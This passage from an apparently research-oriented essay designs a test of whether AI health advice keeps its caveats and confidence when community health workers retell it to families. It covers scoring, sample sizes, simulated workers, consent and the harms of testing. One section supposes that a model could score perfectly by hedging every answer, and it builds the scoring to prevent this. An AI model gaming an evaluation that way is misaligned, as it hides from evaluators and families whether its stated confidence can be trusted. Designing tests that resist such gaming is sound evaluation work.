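The British study tested models from 2024, so its results can't establish how large the gap is today. But if information is lost even when people consult a model directly, a test of relayed use that measures only the model's accuracy, or only the worker's, could miss most of what goes wrong.

### A relay test, step by step

The design proposed below combines parts of the experiments on retelling, the studies of health workers and the bean questions used in surveys. Nobody appears to have run it.

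1. Choose about 40 answers from the model to questions about imaginary children. Clinicians check each one and write down its claim, how far a listener should trust it, its caveat and the best decision for the family. The model should be well calibrated on this set.
2. Give each answer to a health worker on the device she normally uses. Then let a realistic amount of time pass, perhaps an hour, before she speaks to anyone about it.
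3. Draw lots to decide what each listener hears. Some hear the model's full answer, read aloud in their own language. Others hear a worker's retelling and can ask her questions.
4. Record the retelling and any questions.
5. Have an interviewer ask the listener what the advice was, how sure she should be of it, and what would make her do something different.
6. Describe what happens to the imaginary child next and ask what she would do. Score her decision against the clinicians'.

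People given the original must hear it rather than read it, because otherwise the comparison would mix up the effect of retelling with the effect of poor reading. Bilingual speakers should also check that the translation sounds as certain as the English original.

Researchers can apply the formula from the forecast experiments to these data to calculate separate losses for the claim and its reliability. They can also compare the certainty expressed in the recording with that in the model's answer, as researchers did with pairs of texts in the rewriting tests.

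Recordings show whether the worker left out a caveat or the listener didn't take it in. Suppose that 30% of listeners can name the sign to watch for. If the recordings show that workers mentioned it to only 35% of listeners, the workers need a reminder or a better text to read from. If they mentioned it to 90%, the words were probably too hard or too many, and a reminder would help little.

The interviewer should ask the open question, "What would make you do something different?", before describing any change in the child, because "Now he has stopped drinking" gives the answer away. She should then describe several changes, including harmless ones such as a runny nose. A mother who would go to the clinic for every one of them has not understood the caveat, even though she would answer the drinking question correctly.

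The questions are worth repeating the next evening, because a mother who can recite a caveat while the worker is still at the door may forget it within hours.

### Stopping a model from hedging everything

The test set needs both firm and doubtful answers, and both right and wrong ones. If it contained only doubtful answers and the test checked only whether listeners noticed the doubt, a model could get a perfect score by hedging every sentence.

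Suppose the model gives 20 of the 40 answers with 90% confidence, and 18 of them are right. It gives the other 20 with 50% confidence, and 10 are right. The table compares three ways listeners might respond, using calibrated trust, the measure from the study of Rajasthan's health workers.

| What listeners do | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow everything, because every answer sounds sure | 28 of 28 | 12 of 12 | 0 points |
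| Follow nothing, because every answer sounds doubtful | 0 of 28 | 0 of 12 | 0 points |
| Follow only the answers that the model was sure of | 18 of 28 | 2 of 12 | 48 points |

A model can do well only if its firm and doubtful answers still sound different after an intermediary retells them, so one that hedges everything or nothing scores zero.

Calibrated trust cannot be the only score, because the third group of listeners ignores ten right answers. That score also treats all mistakes alike. The clinicians' list of best decisions helps because a listener who chooses the best one gets full marks whatever the child turns out to have. Researchers should also report the results for danger signs separately, so that good scores on colds and coughs don't hide failures on danger signs.

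### How many listeners?

A developer might want to know whether a new wording helps. Suppose that 30% of listeners can state the caveat after a worker retells an ordinary answer, and that the new wording should raise this to 50%. For two groups of equal size, the number of listeners in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.5 and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one of this size. The result is

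n = (1.358 + 0.570)² / 0.04 ≈ 93

This would be enough if every listener heard a different worker. In practice each worker would speak to several people, and a worker who forgets the caveat once may forget it every time. Ten listeners who hear the same worker therefore provide less information than ten who hear different workers. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one worker's listeners are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. With m listeners per worker, the number of listeners has to grow by a factor of

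1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 10 listeners per worker and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each group then needs 93 × 1.9 ≈ 177 listeners, and so 18 workers. Menon and colleagues allow for a fifth of their health workers dropping out or sending too few usable recordings. On the same assumption, a relay test should recruit 23 workers per group.

Nobody has measured ρ for caveats, so a small pilot should come first.

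| Change to detect | Listeners per worker | ρ | Listeners per group | Workers per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 10 | 0.1 | 177 | 18 |
| 30% to 50% | 10 | 0.2 | 261 | 27 |
| 30% to 50% | 5 | 0.1 | 131 | 27 |
| 30% to 40% | 10 | 0.1 | 677 | 68 |

If workers are easy to recruit, a study is more efficient with more workers and fewer listeners per worker. Researchers who ignore the grouping of listeners by worker will overestimate their study's ability to detect an effect. Munnee and colleagues acknowledge that they planned their study as if its 1,080 answers were independent, although each of the 36 participants wrote 30 of them.

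Comparing the original answer with a retelling takes fewer people. Those who hear a recording of the original don't share a worker, so 93 of them would be enough, alongside 177 who hear retellings. Listeners from the same village could still be alike, for instance if the village had a health campaign the month before, so researchers should randomly assign people within each village to hear the recording or a retelling.

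A trial of health outcomes would need far more people. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers on the Kenyan trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people, because such failures are so rare in primary care (NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026)). A relay test with 354 listeners can show whether the advice reached the family intact, which is necessary for it to do any good, but it cannot show that anyone's health improved.

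### Simulated workers as a first screen

A developer with 50 possible wordings cannot test them all in villages. A language model that plays the health worker could retell each one hundreds of times overnight, and the developer would then test only the best two or three with real workers. The relay reward described in the previous section also needs such a simulator.

Simulated users can be a very poor substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the users. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users did. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and illness, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did.

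More importantly, the simulation was poor at predicting which cases people would find hard. When users had to choose what to do, the slope of the line relating real scores to simulated ones was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model. At a slope of 0.33, when simulated users scored 30 points higher on one illness than on another, real users scored only about 10 points higher. When users had to name conditions, the slope was close to zero, so the simulated scores were almost no help in predicting real ones.

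Before relying on a simulated health worker, a developer should compare it with recordings of real ones retelling 30 or so messages. The developer adjusts the simulator using the recordings for half of the messages, then tests it on the other half. For each test message, the developer compares the shares of real and simulated workers who kept the claim, the hedge, the number and the caveat. If the simulator is good, the real and simulated shares rise and fall together with a slope near 1, and the simulated retellings differ from each other about as much as the real ones do.

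The best check of a simulator is whether the wording that performs better with simulated workers also performs better with real ones. Matching the average is not enough. Suppose real workers keep the caveat in 20% of retellings of message A and 60% of retellings of message B, while simulated workers keep it in 60% of A and 20% of B. Both average 40%, but a developer relying on the simulator would choose the wrong message.

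The developer would have to repeat the comparison for each language and type of worker, and whenever the model behind the simulator changes. Even then, a simulator is more useful for rejecting wordings than for approving them. If simulated workers with near-perfect memories often drop a caveat, tired people probably will too. A wording that simulated workers relay correctly still has to be tested with real workers, who may forget the caveat.

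### Consent and honest answers

Many end listeners cannot read a consent form, so someone should read it aloud in their language, ask them to explain it in their own words, and record their spoken agreement in front of a witness they choose. In PATH's Rwandan study, health workers ask their own patients for written consent. That is practical, but a mother may find it hard to refuse the health worker she will need the next time her child is ill. In a relay test, a researcher from outside the village could ask instead and make clear that refusing will not affect the family's care.

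The researchers should also tell listeners beforehand that some of the advice will be wrong and that they will be told which parts by the end. This warning will make listeners more suspicious than usual, so the test will probably underestimate how often families follow wrong advice. But the warning affects listeners to every version equally, so the comparison between versions should remain fair.

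Workers need protection too, because the recordings will contain their mistakes. If a worker thinks her supervisor will hear the recording, she may read the answer word for word, which she would not do on an ordinary visit. The researchers should keep the recordings from her employer and tell her so before she starts.

The questions and answers must all be oral. When the interviewer asks how sure the listener should be, the listener can answer with beans instead of a percentage. The person who scores the recorded answers should not know whether the listener heard the original or a retelling, and a second person should score a sample to check that their scores agree.

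Politeness is a greater problem than low literacy when testing whether people understood a message. A listener who is asked "Did you understand?" will usually say yes, especially to a visitor who has come a long way. Munnee and colleagues mention a similar risk with their eight lay raters, whom they recruited through the organisation's own health coaches. In the Kenyan trial, the median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 both with and without AI, which may reflect either good care or politeness.

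The interviewer can reduce this problem by asking what the listener would do instead of asking for opinions. For example, she can ask, "It is night and he has not drunk since noon. What do you do?" No answer to this is more polite than another. She can also say that she is testing the message, not the listener or the health worker. She should not be the person who gave the advice. If people do not want to criticise a neighbour, she might ask what another mother in the village would have understood.

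### When the test itself does harm

A test that includes wrong medical advice can leave people believing it. Using imaginary patients reduces the danger, but a mother might still hear that a feverish child who won't drink can wait until Monday, and remember this when her own child is ill. She may also tell her sister, who was not in the study and won't hear the correction.

To test dangerous mistakes, researchers could invent the illness as well as the child, so that nobody can apply the wrong rule to a real disease. But listeners then cannot use what they already know to spot the mistake, so they may follow wrong advice more often than they would in real life. When a test uses a real illness, the wrong advice should err only towards caution, for example by recommending an unnecessary clinic visit.

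The interviewer should correct every mistake before she leaves and ask the listener to repeat the correct advice. Corrections, like any other message, can lose details when retold, so a short recording or a phone number for questions would help. A call the next day could check which version the family remembers.

If a wording does well with imaginary cases, the next step is a small trial during real visits, without any planted mistakes. It could be supervised like the CHEWA trial, in which medical experts review the transcripts within the hour. If they find unsafe advice, one of them calls the worker, who follows a protocol to reach the patient and correct the treatment. In a relay test, the experts would need to see the worker's words as well as the AI model's, because a safe answer can become unsafe when the worker repeats it.

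Such supervision is affordable in a trial but not in a national service. Rwandan doctors received $9.17 for each set of answers they assessed, and at that rate reviewing 354 conversations once each would cost about $3,250. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that even at a tenth of that rate, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. A health service could instead check a random sample each month, plus any conversation in which the model's answer included a danger sign that the worker's answer left out.
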